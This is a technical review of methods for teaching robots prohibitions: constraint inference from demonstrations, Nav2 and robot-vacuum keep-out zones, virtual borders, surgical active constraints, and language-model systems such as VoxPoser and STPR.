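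*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents the newest method for inferring prohibitions from better routes that the demonstrator didn't take. Many earlier methods need either a formula for how the robot moves or a chance to experiment, during which the robot may do the prohibited thing. This method needs neither, because it trains a model of the robot's movement on the safe demonstrations alone. It randomly varies the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict where each variation leads. If a variation would have earned a higher reward than the demonstrator did, the method trains a network to treat it as a violation.

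This step is valid if the demonstrator took the best allowed route. Suppose a variation earns more than the demonstrator's actions, counting the most the robot could still earn afterwards within the rules. If the variation broke no rule, the robot could follow it and then continue in the best allowed way, which would give an allowed route better than the demonstrator's. That is impossible, so the variation must break a rule. Later earnings have to count because a short cut may lead to a dead end.

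In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true prohibited regions averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, despite also receiving recordings that might contain violations. For every method, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15% of the map as prohibited, so the comparison measures how well each method located the region but not how well it judged the region's size. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The largest drop was from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000, but another robot still broke the rule in 17.6 steps per 1,000.

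*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses which tasks people should demonstrate, in order to find prohibitions that ordinary demonstrations don't reveal. The algorithm estimates the boundary of the prohibited region and how uncertain each part of it is. It then finds a very uncertain point and picks a start and a goal on either side, so that a demonstrator who wants a short path has to pass close to it. This deliberately makes p large in the likelihood formula. With a simulated quadcopter, the algorithm classified 99.2% of sampled points correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when it chose starts and goals at random. Qiu and colleagues also tested it on a real seven-jointed arm and judged the results better there too, but gave no accuracy figure. The algorithm can only learn prohibitions on quantities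 that its designers included. If it describes prohibitions purely by position, it can't learn that the cup must stay upright.

### Mistakes and habits

All these methods rely on a demonstrator who behaves nearly as well as possible, but people dawdle and get distracted. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration may exceed the best allowed route by up to a fraction δ, in length or whatever else the task minimizes. Only routes that beat the demonstration by more than this margin count as certain violations, so the robot learns less when δ is larger. If the cup's detour is 60 cm long and δ is 0.1, routes shorter than about 54.5 cm count, including a direct route of 40 cm over the laptop. If δ is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 40 cm and the direct route no longer counts.

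Chou and colleagues also applied a graded rule to demonstrations from people steering a car in a simulator. They treated any route with a cost below 90% of the driver's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability that a route was unsafe steadily to zero as its cost approached the driver's. The error was the largest in any of their experiments, which they had expected because some of these labels are bound to be wrong.

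Careless demonstrators may also break the rule themselves. Scobee and Sastry's formula rules out any prohibition that even one demonstration violates, so passing the cup over the laptop once would cancel hundreds of detours around it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) avoids this by learning soft constraints, which penalize violations without ruling them out. The result is an avoidance cost, so a robot may break the rule when the detour gets long enough. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) likewise accepts some potentially unsafe steps in exchange for higher reward.

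*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats the recorded actions as approximate. The robot considers slightly different actions that the person may have meant and chooses a simple, consistent explanation of the whole set. In its example, a robot arm learned to hit a puck every time, although the person occasionally missed. A robot using this approach could disregard an accidental brush against the vase, but also a slight swerve that the person made on purpose.

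Habits are harder to deal with than mistakes because they are consistent. Suppose two routes around the vase are equally long, and a left-handed person always takes the left one. A model that considers only distance gives the right-hand route a probability of one half on each trip. After five trips, the formula raises the likelihood of a prohibition on the right-hand route by a factor of 32, as it did for the laptop. If the assumed reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, such as comfort, the algorithm will tend to infer a prohibition instead. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function for a related reason. If the prohibition were just another penalty, it would be unclear whether a person made a movement to avoid that penalty or to do better at the original aim.

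Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests a partial solution. Their baseline came from people crossing the empty floor, so the evidence for the obstacle was the change in behaviour after it appeared. That baseline described only a preference about distance, but a richer one could include habits. In the kitchen, the robot would need recordings of the same person carrying cups past the vase when no rule applied. If that person went left 95% of the time in those recordings, p for the right-hand route would be 0.05, and five more trips on the left would favour a prohibition by a factor of only 1.3.

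### Several prohibitions for the same evidence

Even perfect demonstrations usually fit many prohibitions. Peng and Billard describe inferring prohibitions from demonstrations as an ill-posed problem with infinitely many valid solutions. If the demonstrator always moves the cup around the laptop, the rule might be to avoid the space above the laptop, to avoid the whole middle of the table, or to keep liquids away from anything electrical. All three rules fit the demonstrations, but they require different behavior when somebody moves the laptop or the robot picks up a dry sponge. A robot that learned the rule as a set of coordinates would keep avoiding the same patch of table after the laptop was gone.

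One cautious approach is to keep every prohibition consistent with the demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed unsafe only if all of these prohibitions rule it out, and as guaranteed safe only if none of them does. A careful robot would also avoid the states on which the prohibitions disagree, though its routes would be longer.

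Another approach is to add outside knowledge. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns from videos of people, using the areas they avoid and small signs such as detours, and combines this evidence with a language model's prior estimate of which pairs of objects are risky together. Scobee and Sastry instead treat every prohibition as equally plausible at the outset. The prior can make a large difference. Suppose that, based on general knowledge, a rule against carrying tea over a laptop starts with even odds, while a rule against passing a vase on the right starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. If the demonstrations multiply the odds of both rules by the same factor of 32, the probability of the laptop rule rises to 97% and that of the vase rule to only 3%.

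### Recordings of what went wrong

A person could also show the robot a violation, for example by carrying the cup over the laptop and marking the recording as bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) describes a method that trains on separate recordings of expert and undesirable behaviour. The method still performed well with a single bad recording. In the same comparison, one earlier method failed to use bad recordings effectively, and another learned from them in only one task.

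The label here is just the set a recording belongs to. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) also separates whole recordings into successes and failures, but trains one network on both. An extra term in training pushes the network to distribute its attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) differently for successes and failures.

A failure label on a whole recording, like a more efficient route that nobody took, indicates that something is wrong but not what. If a cup starts and ends in the right place but passes over a laptop on the way, most of the recording shows exactly what the robot should do. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises methods that steer the robot away from every step of a failed run, because they throw away the correct parts. Its method detects where a failed run diverges from correct behaviour and discourages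 imitation only there.

Other systems ask a human expert to grade some or all of the demonstrations, according to *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. A low grade doesn't show that the robot must avoid what it saw, since a clumsy but harmless run may get the same grade as one that breaks a vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations, so a punishment may mean only that the robot did worse than the person expected.

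Violations can also be difficult or dangerous to record on real systems, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues avoid unsafe data. A person can stage a violation by carrying an empty cup over a laptop, but the robot then has to generalise from that harmless motion to a full cup. AnySafe uses photographs of forbidden outcomes, and a photograph of a broken vase is easier to obtain than a demonstration of breaking one.

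### A room as a record of past behaviour

Sometimes the robot has no recordings and can only observe the room as it is. The method of Shah and colleagues can still infer from an intact vase that somebody took care of it. It considers many reward functions that the previous occupant might have had. For each one, it works out how that person would probably have behaved and how likely that behavior is to have left the room in its current state.

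The calculation is similar to the one for demonstrations. Suppose a careless person would break the vase with probability q each time they walked past it, and a careful person never would. After n walks, the vase is (1/(1 − q))ⁿ times as likely to be intact if the person was careful as if they were careless. With q = 0.2 and ten walks, this factor is about 9. For a vase out of the person's way, like the one Shah and colleagues' robot walked over, q is 0 and the factor stays at 1 however long the person has lived there.

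Working through every possible past is feasible only in small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses learned models to simulate the person's actions backwards from the observed state. From a single state, the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill on simulated robots. However, that skill was something the person did, and a prohibition would have to be inferred from something the person avoided.

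*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a household example of such avoidance, a carpet with no footprints. People must have deliberately kept off it, so the robot can infer that it should too. To make this inference, the robot has to assume how long people had been using the room before it arrived. A carpet with no footprints in a busy hallway is strong evidence if it has been there for a year, but almost none if somebody laid it this morning.

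## Keep-out zones drawn on a map

A keep-out zone is a region, marked by a person, that the robot must not enter. The person states the prohibition directly, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from anyone's behaviour, and the route planner treats the region like a wall. Keep-out zones are the most widely used visual prohibition, and many people know them from the phone apps that control robot vacuums.

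### From a rectangle to a detour

Suppose the vase now stands on the kitchen floor and its owner wants a robot vacuum to avoid it. As iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?* explains, the owner adds a rectangle to the map of the home in the app. The zone applies whether the owner starts the robot by phone, by voice or with its button. If the robot gets stuck several times in one area, the app recommends a zone there.

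Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, can use a drawn shape to change a robot's route. It divides the floor into a grid called a costmap and gives each cell a cost. The cost is 0 for open floor, 253 for a cell so close to an obstacle that the robot would certainly hit it, 254 for an obstacle, and 255 for unknown space.

Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* tells the user to copy the map as an image file and paint the forbidden areas black in an ordinary image editor. The painted copy is called a mask. Nav2 reads the darkness of each pixel as a value from 0 to 100, and Nav2 then converts that value to a cost in proportion:

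cost = 254 × value / 100

A black pixel therefore gets a costmap value of 254, the same as a wall. If each cell is 5 cm wide, a 60 cm square around the vase marks 144 cells as wall.

Mask values from 1 to 99 mark floor that the robot may cross but should preferably avoid. Even 99 gives a cost of only 251, which a planner will accept if the alternatives are bad enough. The user has to change a setting to represent these values with grey pixels, because by default Nav2 treats dark pixels as forbidden, light ones as free and anything in between as unknown.

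Nav2 then combines the mask with the ordinary map, using the mask's cost only where it is higher than the existing cost or where the existing cost is unknown (Merzlyakov, 2020, *keepout_filter.cpp*). A pale patch on the mask therefore can't erase a wall. The planner looks for the lowest-cost route that avoids the forbidden cells, so it goes around the vase, or finds no route if the zone blocks the only doorway.

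The planner also has to allow for the robot's size. Nav2 does this for ordinary obstacles with a step called inflation, which Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* describes as spreading cost outwards from each obstacle. Every cell closer than r, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, becomes impassable. Beyond that the cost decays exponentially. With Nav2's cost values, the formula in ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* becomes

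cost = 252 × e^(−k(d − r))

where d is the distance from the obstacle in metres and k sets how fast the cost falls. The default k is 10, and inflation stops 55 cm from the obstacle. For a round robot with a radius of 17 cm, a cell 27 cm away costs about 93 and a cell 37 cm away about 34. The robot's centre therefore can't come closer than 17 cm, and the planner prefers to leave more room than that.

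### Gaps in the boundary

Nav2 doesn't inflate keep-out zones by default. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* explains that inflation makes no sense for other kinds of mask, such as speed limits, so Nav2 leaves it out for all of them. Some planners check the cost at the robot's centre before they consider its whole outline. With these, the vacuum's centre stays outside the rectangle, but its edge can reach up to 17 cm inside. If the owner drew the rectangle 10 cm from the vase, the robot could still hit it. Adding a second inflation step after the mask fixes this, and PAL Robotics, a robot manufacturer, includes that step in an example configuration.

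Nav2 also keeps two costmaps, a global one for planning the route and a local one for steering. If the zone is only in the global costmap, the planned route goes around the vase, but the robot can still stray into the zone while steering. If the zone is only in the local costmap, the robot stays out but may receive a route that leads through it. The documentation recommends putting the zone in both.

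A robot already inside a zone, perhaps because someone put it down there, has forbidden cells all around it. An optional setting lets it leave by reducing their cost to 252, which is very high but passable. In Merzlyakov's code, this reduction applies to all the marked cells being updated, including those of other zones, so a robot escaping one zone could also drive through another.

If the mask never arrives, for example because the program that supplies it has crashed, the filter logs a warning every two seconds and leaves the costmap unchanged. Unless another part of the system stops the robot, it drives as if nobody had drawn any zones.

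These gaps are easier to find and fix than errors in a learned rule. Anyone can open the mask and see which cells are forbidden, and an engineer can check the settings to see whether Nav2 inflates them. A rule that a neural network learned from demonstrations can't be inspected this way, so people have to find its boundary by testing.

### Boxes for robot arms

A zone on a floor map has no height, but an arm working above a table needs a three-dimensional one. PickNik's *Keepout Zones and Saving/Loading Planning Scene* describes such zones in MoveIt Pro, a program for controlling robot arms. The user adds a box to a 3D model of the workspace and sets its size, position and rotation. On the kitchen table, a tall box over the laptop would keep the whole arm out.

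Every box has a name that appears in MoveIt Pro's error messages, so an operator can tell which zone made a movement impossible. Users can make a box at most 80% transparent, so that it stays visible as long as it blocks movement. A zone loaded from a file applies only to movements planned afterwards, not to one already under way.

MoveIt Pro also has rules that allow particular objects to overlap. In principle, an engineer could use them to let the arm and a dry sponge pass through the box over the laptop while still blocking the cup. But the engineer has to write these exceptions separately from the box, and the program doesn't save them in its scene files, so a box reloaded from a file blocks the sponge again.

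### Marking the floor itself

A zone drawn on a map may end up in the wrong place because it is hard to match a point on the map with a point on a bare stretch of floor. A group at Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences and the University of Magdeburg therefore developed ways to mark zones, which they call virtual borders, in the room itself.

In the first version of their method, described in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2017), Sprute, Rasch and colleagues had a person lead the robot around the border with a 10 cm cube that has a printed code on each side. The robot follows the cube to the start of the border. When the person shows a second code, the robot keeps following but records its path. A third code ends the recording, and the person then holds the cube on the side of the border that should be off limits. To protect a carpet, they hold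 it over the carpet. If they hold it outside the border instead, the robot may go only on the carpet.

Sprute and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 97.9% over 50 trials, in which leading the robot along borders of 4 to 13 m took between 59 and 176 seconds. The accuracy figure is misleadingly high because it counts every cell of the map, including floor that nobody wanted to mark. A carpet of 2 by 1.25 m covers about 12% of the 6.1 by 3.5 m test room, so a map with no zone would be 88% correct. The group's later papers use a stricter measure, which divides the overlap between the drawn and intended zones by the total area the two cover. On that measure, the cube method scored 86.6% with a practised user.

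*This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer. The robot still follows the spot, partly because its camera sees only a small area and partly because its movement shows the user which border it is recording. If the two ends of the path nearly meet, the software treats it as a closed loop. Otherwise it extends both ends to the walls, so one short line can close off half a room. But a user who stops too early on the way around the vase could also divide the room in two by mistake.

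The group then tried a tablet that shows the room through its camera. The user points the tablet at spots on the floor to place the zone's corners, and the zone appears on the live picture. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) compared the three methods in two experiments. In one, 15 first-time users each marked the same carpet. In the other, one practised user marked ten different borders five times each.

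| Method | Overlap, first-time users | Time, first-time users | Overlap, practised user | Time, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |
| Cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |

The tablet was about three times as fast because nobody had to wait for the robot to drive along the border, but accuracy did not differ significantly. An overlap of 68.5% would correspond to an error of about 16 cm if a user marked the carpet too large by the same amount on every side, or about 13 cm if they marked it too small. An error of that size hardly matters for a carpet, but around a vase it could use up most of the safety margin.

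*A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders* (2019) tested the tablet against the cube, the laser pointer and a graphical interface with 25 participants, who also rated the tablet highest for intuitiveness, comfort, ease of learning and feedback. However, 36% of the participants preferred the laser pointer, according to *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019). That paper added room cameras, a screen that displays the border and a smart speaker for commands to the laser pointer and robot. With these additions, users marked borders significantly faster than with the laser pointer and robot alone, and rated the experience better.

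### The shape and the prohibition

In all of these systems the drawing contributes only a shape, and something else turns the shape into a prohibition. The group's formal definition of a virtual border makes this explicit. A border is a triple

V = (P, s, δ)

where P is the drawn line, s is a point on the side of the line that the user wants to change, and δ is the probability that the area is occupied. The line itself forbids nothing. With δ = 1, the software marks the area around s as occupied and the robot stays out. With δ = 0, the same line and the same point would mark it as open floor. Sprute and colleagues suggest that a value of 0.75 could mean "avoid unless necessary", but in their experiments with the smart home they used only 1.

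A Nav2 mask is just as ambiguous. The user has to set its type to 0 in a settings file to make it a keep-out mask. The same kind of greyscale image can instead set a speed limit, and *Speed Restriction Support Now Available* gives the example of a warehouse robot that slows down near boxes of crystal vases. Another filter, announced in *New Binary Costmap Filter*, can use a mask to switch off a robot's cameras in places such as bathrooms.

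Robot vacuums present the same choice to ordinary users. iRobot's *Image Review Help* describes a feature that shows the owner a picture of an obstacle the robot avoided, together with four buttons:

- "Add Keep Out Zone" makes the robot avoid the area from then on.
- "Temporary obstacle here" makes it try to clean the area next time.
- "No Obstacle Here" makes it ignore its own detections in that area.
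- "I'm not sure" leaves the robot to try again in the future.

The picture and the area are the same in each case, and the button the owner chooses determines whether anything is prohibited. The button has a text label, so even this visual method relies on a few words.

Speech can replace the button. *Learning Spatial Representation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration in Joint Manual Tasks*, by Zamani, Beik Mohammadi and colleagues, describes a 2018 system from the University of Hamburg in which a person assembles a Tangram, a puzzle of seven flat pieces, at a table shared with a robot arm. A camera above the table tracks the person's fingertip. The person outlines a region with a finger and says what it is for, and only these words distinguish one kind of region from another. The robot must not enter the region where the person will build the puzzle or cover the region that holds a printed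 pattern, and it should hand over the pieces in a third.

The words also determine how strict a region is, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (fully restricted). "Absolutely do not touch my new smartphone here" should score higher than a request to stay away from the pattern if possible. The planner treats restricted regions as physical obstacles. If the robot can't do its job without breaking a rule, it relaxes the least strict one first, and should then move more slowly or announce what it is doing. Zamani and colleagues presented this as preliminary work and gave no violation rate, so it is unclear how reliably the system matched strictness to a person's wording.

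### Forbidden regions in surgery

Surgical robots need keep-out zones even when a skilled person is steering. In surgery through the nose, a surgeon works with instruments 100 to 300 mm long and 3 to 4 mm thick, in a space 20 to 30 mm across. The endoscope shows only the area around the tips, so the shafts may hit tissue or each other out of view. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) presents a controller that keeps the instruments out of these zones whatever movement the surgeon commands.

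For each region, the controller limits how fast the instrument can approach:

speed of approach ≤ η × (d − d_safe)

Here d is the current distance, d_safe is the smallest distance allowed, and η sets how early the instrument begins to slow down. With η = 2 per second, an instrument 10 mm from the limit may approach at up to 20 mm/s, one 1 mm away at up to 2 mm/s, and one at the limit can't move any closer. The rule doesn't restrict movement along the boundary, so the surgeon can still slide an instrument past a delicate structure. Many earlier methods acted only when the instrument reached the boundary, which could make it jerk.

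The region can also move. If another instrument comes closer, its movement counts towards the speed of approach, so the controller may have to back the first instrument away. The software must therefore track or estimate the moving object's velocity. Marinho and colleagues tested the system with two real robot arms in a 3D-printed model of a head. It kept the instruments from hitting each other or their surroundings, and it also worked when a person steered the robot to cut a flexible membrane.

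Engineers build these regions from points, lines and planes, and the controller checks several parts of each instrument against them. The resulting boundary is far more exact than one drawn with a finger, but it requires an accurate model of the patient and the tools.

### Zones with time limits and exceptions

A zone drawn on a floor map usually stays in force until somebody removes it. Nav2's *Keep Out Zones* gives the example of a courier robot that must avoid the area where a forklift unloads trucks. The danger exists only during unloading, but a painted mask closes the area all day unless someone replaces it.

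*Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator type an instruction such as "avoid Zone A for the next thirty minutes". A language model converts the sentence into a structured rule, a program checks the rule, and the software writes a cost of 254 into the zone's cells until the time is up. A rule can also have exceptions, such as opening a forbidden passage during a fire alarm. In a physical maze, this exception shortened the robot's trip from 46 to 27 seconds.

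As with the vacuum's buttons, the zones are already labelled on the map, so the language model never has to invent coordinates. The sentence adds only what to do about a zone and for how long. In five runs with each method, Chae and colleagues' zones had the same effect as Nav2's own filter, and the costmap values were identical across 45,384 sampled cells in and around the zone.

Errors arise when a model translates the operator's instruction into a rule. On 150 test commands, the best of four models produced the right rule 142 times, and the checking program accepted three of its wrong rules. The weakest produced the right rule 107 times, and the program accepted 20 of its wrong ones. Of the 40 wrong rules accepted across all four models, six left out a prohibition that the operator had asked for. The program can reject a malformed or contradictory rule, but it can't detect a missing prohibition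 because the rule is still valid without it. Chae and colleagues suggest showing operators the proposed rule next to their instruction so that they can spot omissions.

Even a correct rule is weaker than its cost of 254 implies, because the system writes it only into the global costmap. The planned route avoids the zone, but the steering software doesn't treat the zone as a hard constraint.

### Rules that don't fit a region

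A keep-out zone covers a fixed area of the map. If the owner moves the vase to the other side of the kitchen, the zone still blocks the old spot and the vase is unprotected. iRobot recommends keep-out zones for things that stay put, such as power strips and Wi-Fi routers, and the "temporary obstacle" button for headphones, charging cords and stray socks. To protect a movable vase with a zone alone, the owner would have to redraw the zone after each move or block every spot where the vase might stand. VoxPoser avoids this problem by penalising movement near objects it recognises, and other systems paint obstacles directly into the robot's camera image.

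Hazards that move on their own, such as a cat, are harder still because they can leave a zone drawn on a map. Chae and colleagues' system can set a keep-out circle of 0.1 to 10 m around a detected person or forklift, but this depends on the robot's camera and object-recognition software.

A prohibited outcome, such as a tea spill, has no natural shape on a map, so the owner has to guess where a spill is likely and forbid those places instead. A zone over the laptop also blocks the harmless sponge, and it doesn't help if the cup tips over just outside it and the tea runs under the keyboard.

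Rules about how to do a task are slightly easier to put on a map, since a speed mask can slow the robot down in a particular place. But each cell of a costmap holds a single number for a patch of floor. It can't record the angle of a cup or whether the cup is full, so the robot has to be told to "keep it level" in some other way.

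## VoxPoser: avoidance costs around objects

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for robot arms that turns any warning in a typed instruction into an avoidance cost around the object concerned. In the main example, "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", that object is the vase. The system looks for the vase before each movement, so it can still protect the vase if it has been moved.

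VoxPoser ran on GPT-4, which newer language models have long since overtaken, but its approach is still in use. The 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* groups VoxPoser with later systems such as ReKep, which describes a task as a series of relations between marked points on objects. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) adapts it for robots that drive around a home.

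### From a sentence to a grid of costs

The language model splits the instruction into stages, such as grasping the handle and pulling it outwards, and writes a short Python program for each stage rather than steering the arm.

The program calls an object detector to find the handle and the vase. The detector draws a box around the vase in the camera image, another network picks out the pixels in the box that belong to the vase, and a tracker follows those pixels from frame to frame. Depth cameras measure the distance to the surface at each pixel, which gives the vase's position and shape in three dimensions.

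The program then fills in two grids, an affordance map and an avoidance map, that cover the space around the robot and are 100 cells on each side. The affordance map marks the handle as a target. The avoidance map starts at 0 everywhere, and the program writes a higher number into every cell within some radius of the vase. The language model chooses the radius and the number because the user said only "watch out".

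At this point both grids are nearly empty, so they would give no guidance to a gripper in the middle of the room. VoxPoser therefore replaces each value in the affordance map with one based on the cell's distance from the handle. It blurs the avoidance map with a Gaussian filter, so that the penalty fades with distance from the vase. Finally, it rescales both maps and adds them, with a weight of 2 for the handle and 1 for the vase.

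A greedy planner searches the combined grid for a path, in its simplest form by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the lowest value. The robot moves to the first point on the path, and the planner then searches again, five times a second. The language model doesn't have to run again, because the program stays the same and only the detected positions change. If someone moves the vase while the drawer is opening, the penalty moves with it.

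The published description of the signs is inconsistent. The introduction gives low values to the vase's surroundings, but the appendix gives them high values, which are supposed to repel the gripper. The planner's cost is the negative of the weighted sum of both maps. Read literally with the appendix's values, this makes the cells around the vase the cheapest of all, and the gripper would head straight for it. The robots in the experiments mostly kept their distance, so the software presumably doesn't work this way. A consistent version is

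cost = 2D + A

where D is the rescaled distance from the handle, A is the rescaled penalty around the vase, and lower is better. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025), which builds a similar pair of maps, uses these signs.

### A row of six cells

The weights determine whether the vase's penalty is large enough to stop the gripper. Suppose the gripper has to reach the handle along a row of six cells. The vase stands beside the third cell and a cupboard blocks the other side, so there is no other route.

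| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (handle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from handle, 2D | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty for the vase, A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each step toward the handle takes 0.4 off the total, and the penalty rises by at most 0.3 from one cell to the next, so the total falls at every step and the gripper moves straight past the vase. If both weights were 1, the first three totals would be 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a greedy planner would not leave the first cell.

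With a hard constraint, the software might instead remove every cell with a penalty above 0.5. The third cell would be gone whatever the weights were, so the planner would find no route and the drawer would stay shut. That is probably the right result if the vase is valuable, but the user would rather have the drawer open if the vase is plastic.

VoxPoser's grid is much finer than this row. If the farthest cell is 100 cells from the handle, each step toward the handle lowers the cost by only about 0.02. A penalty that rises to 0.6 over 10 cells adds 0.06 per cell, which stops a greedy planner. If blurring spreads the same rise over 40 cells, the penalty adds only 0.015 per cell and the gripper moves through it. More blurring therefore makes the penalty wider but easier to cross.

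The rescaling also limits what the language model can express. If it stretches the highest penalty to 1, as such rescaling usually does, a penalty of 500 around the vase has the same effect as a penalty of 5. The model can widen the penalized area or give the vase a higher penalty than another obstacle, but it can't make avoiding a single vase matter more relative to reaching the drawer.

The planner also considers only the gripper's position, so the cost doesn't keep the elbow away from the vase. But VoxPoser can handle rules about how the robot moves that don't fit on a floor map, because the language model can fill in more grids for speed, gripper angle and whether the gripper is open. These grids aren't part of the cost. The planner chooses the path first, and the robot then adopts the speed and angle stored for each point on it, so a rule such as "half speed near the vase" isn't traded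 off against progress toward the handle.

### How much the experiments tested avoidance

Huang and colleagues tested avoidance in one of five tasks on a real robot arm. The robot had to move to a position above one household object while staying away from another, for example a mug and headphones. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, and in 8 of 10 when the researchers pushed the arm or moved the objects during the task. The other tasks were setting a table, closing a drawer, opening a bottle and sweeping up paper.

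The simulated experiments covered 13 tasks with coloured blocks, two of which required the robot to keep away from something. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts. "New" means the instruction used blocks, places or distances that weren't in the examples in the language model's prompt.

| Simulated task | Familiar details | New details |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a place, staying at least a given distance from a block | 85% | 90% |
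| Move to a place, at a given speed when near a block | 100% | 95% |
| Push a block to a place | 80% | 75% |
| Push a block to a place, staying away from an obstacle | 45% | 55% |

The robot kept its distance well when only its own gripper had to avoid the block. Pushing was harder, and the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts without an obstacle and in 20 of 40 with one. A pushed block doesn't follow a planned path as precisely as a gripper does, and VoxPoser predicted its movement with a simple rule that shifts the block in the direction of the push.

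These success rates don't show how often the robot came too close to the obstacle, because a failed attempt may just have missed its target. The required distances were also short, from 3 to 11 cm, and the obstacles were blocks that could be bumped without harm. The results show that the language model can turn a stated distance into a suitable map, but not how well it would choose a distance given only an instruction like "watch out for the vase".

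Huang and colleagues also traced the sources of error, using a simulator that could supply perfect perception or perfect predictions of movement. VoxPoser made fewer errors overall than two alternatives, one that learned cost maps from examples and one in which a language model chose from a list of ready-made movements. Most of its remaining errors came from perception. These errors are a particular problem for prohibitions because they can go unnoticed. If the detector misses the handle, the robot can't open the drawer and the user will notice, but if it misses the vase, the avoidance map stays at 0 and the robot opens the drawer without trying to avoid the vase.

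### Functions that forbid points

A cost map can't make a robot refuse a task, because the planner can still route through even the highest-cost cells. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) make this objection to VoxPoser in *Don't Do That!* and propose a hard constraint instead. In their system, STPR, a language model writes a Python function that takes a point's coordinates and returns "true" if the point is off limits. For the kitchen table, such a function might return "true" for any point above the laptop.

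The software scatters 1,000 random points through the forbidden region and keeps those for which the function returns "true". An ordinary route planner treats these points as imaginary obstacles and discards any position within the robot's radius of one. If the planner runs out of positions, it reports that no route exists.

Seffo and colleagues tested STPR in a simulated house with four hazards that the robot's sensors couldn't detect as hazards:

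- the area that a security camera can see;
- a hole hidden under a carpet;
- a kitchen that the robot must not enter while an animal is inside;
- the heat around a fireplace.

STPR gave the right answer in all ten runs of each scenario. In the camera and kitchen scenarios, it correctly found that no permitted route existed. For the fireplace, it sent the robot through another door, on a route of about 20 m. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to draw a route on a picture of the house, it avoided the hole every time but failed every run of the other three scenarios. Its fireplace routes were shorter, at about 15 m, because they did not avoid the heat.

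The constraint depends on how dense the points are. With 100 points instead of 1,000, STPR produced invalid routes in the camera and fireplace scenarios. On a 4 m by 4 m floor, 100 points leave one point per 40 by 40 cm square, and a small robot can fit through gaps that size. The constraint also depends on the function being correct, because the planner enforces a wrong one just as strictly. The smallest language model tested couldn't write a correct function for any scenario.

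The same paper compares STPR with VoxPoser and reports that VoxPoser succeeded only with the hole. It marked the animal but still drove through the kitchen, passed too close to the fireplace, and couldn't represent the camera's field of view. However, Seffo and colleagues had heavily altered VoxPoser. They removed the language model's programs and the cost maps, turned the detected objects into solid obstacles, and gave them to the route planner that STPR used. The original VoxPoser could have put a margin around the fireplace, because its programs write values within a chosen radius, and in simulation it usually kept a stated distance from blocks. So the comparison shows that marking only the visible object isn't enough, but it doesn't test VoxPoser's weighting or its use of language.

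STPR also doesn't locate objects, which is what VoxPoser does best. The prompt for the fireplace already contained its coordinates, a heat intensity, a safe threshold and a minimum distance. If the owner moved a vase, STPR would need other software to find it again.

One map can hold both costs and hard constraints. *RECAST* (2026), a navigation system, gives each obstacle a hole in its cost map, with a depth that depends on how passable the obstacle is. If an instruction reduces an obstacle's passability score to zero, the system cuts that area out of the map, which makes it a hard constraint. Obstacles with higher scores keep a graded penalty.

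### Boxes that the arm may not enter

VoxPoser's planner uses a cost map to choose the path, so a prohibition can be added to the map as a penalty. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no cost map to edit. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) enforce the prohibition by applying a safety filter to the network's output.

An image network outlines each obstacle in views from several cameras, and the software uses depth data to turn the outlines into a three-dimensional box. In the experiments, however, the researchers drew the boxes themselves to make sure they were reliable. The software also covers the arm with imaginary spheres, and every sphere must stay outside every box. If a sphere around the wrist has a radius of 8 cm and its centre is 20 cm from the box, the wrist has 12 cm of clearance. Unlike VoxPoser's cost, this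 constraint covers more of the arm than just the gripper.

The filter changes the network's movements so that they slide along the limit instead of crossing it. If something knocks the arm past the limit, a correction pushes it back. The network outputs about 15 movements a second, and the filter adjusts them 60 times a second because a fast arm can hit something between two outputs.

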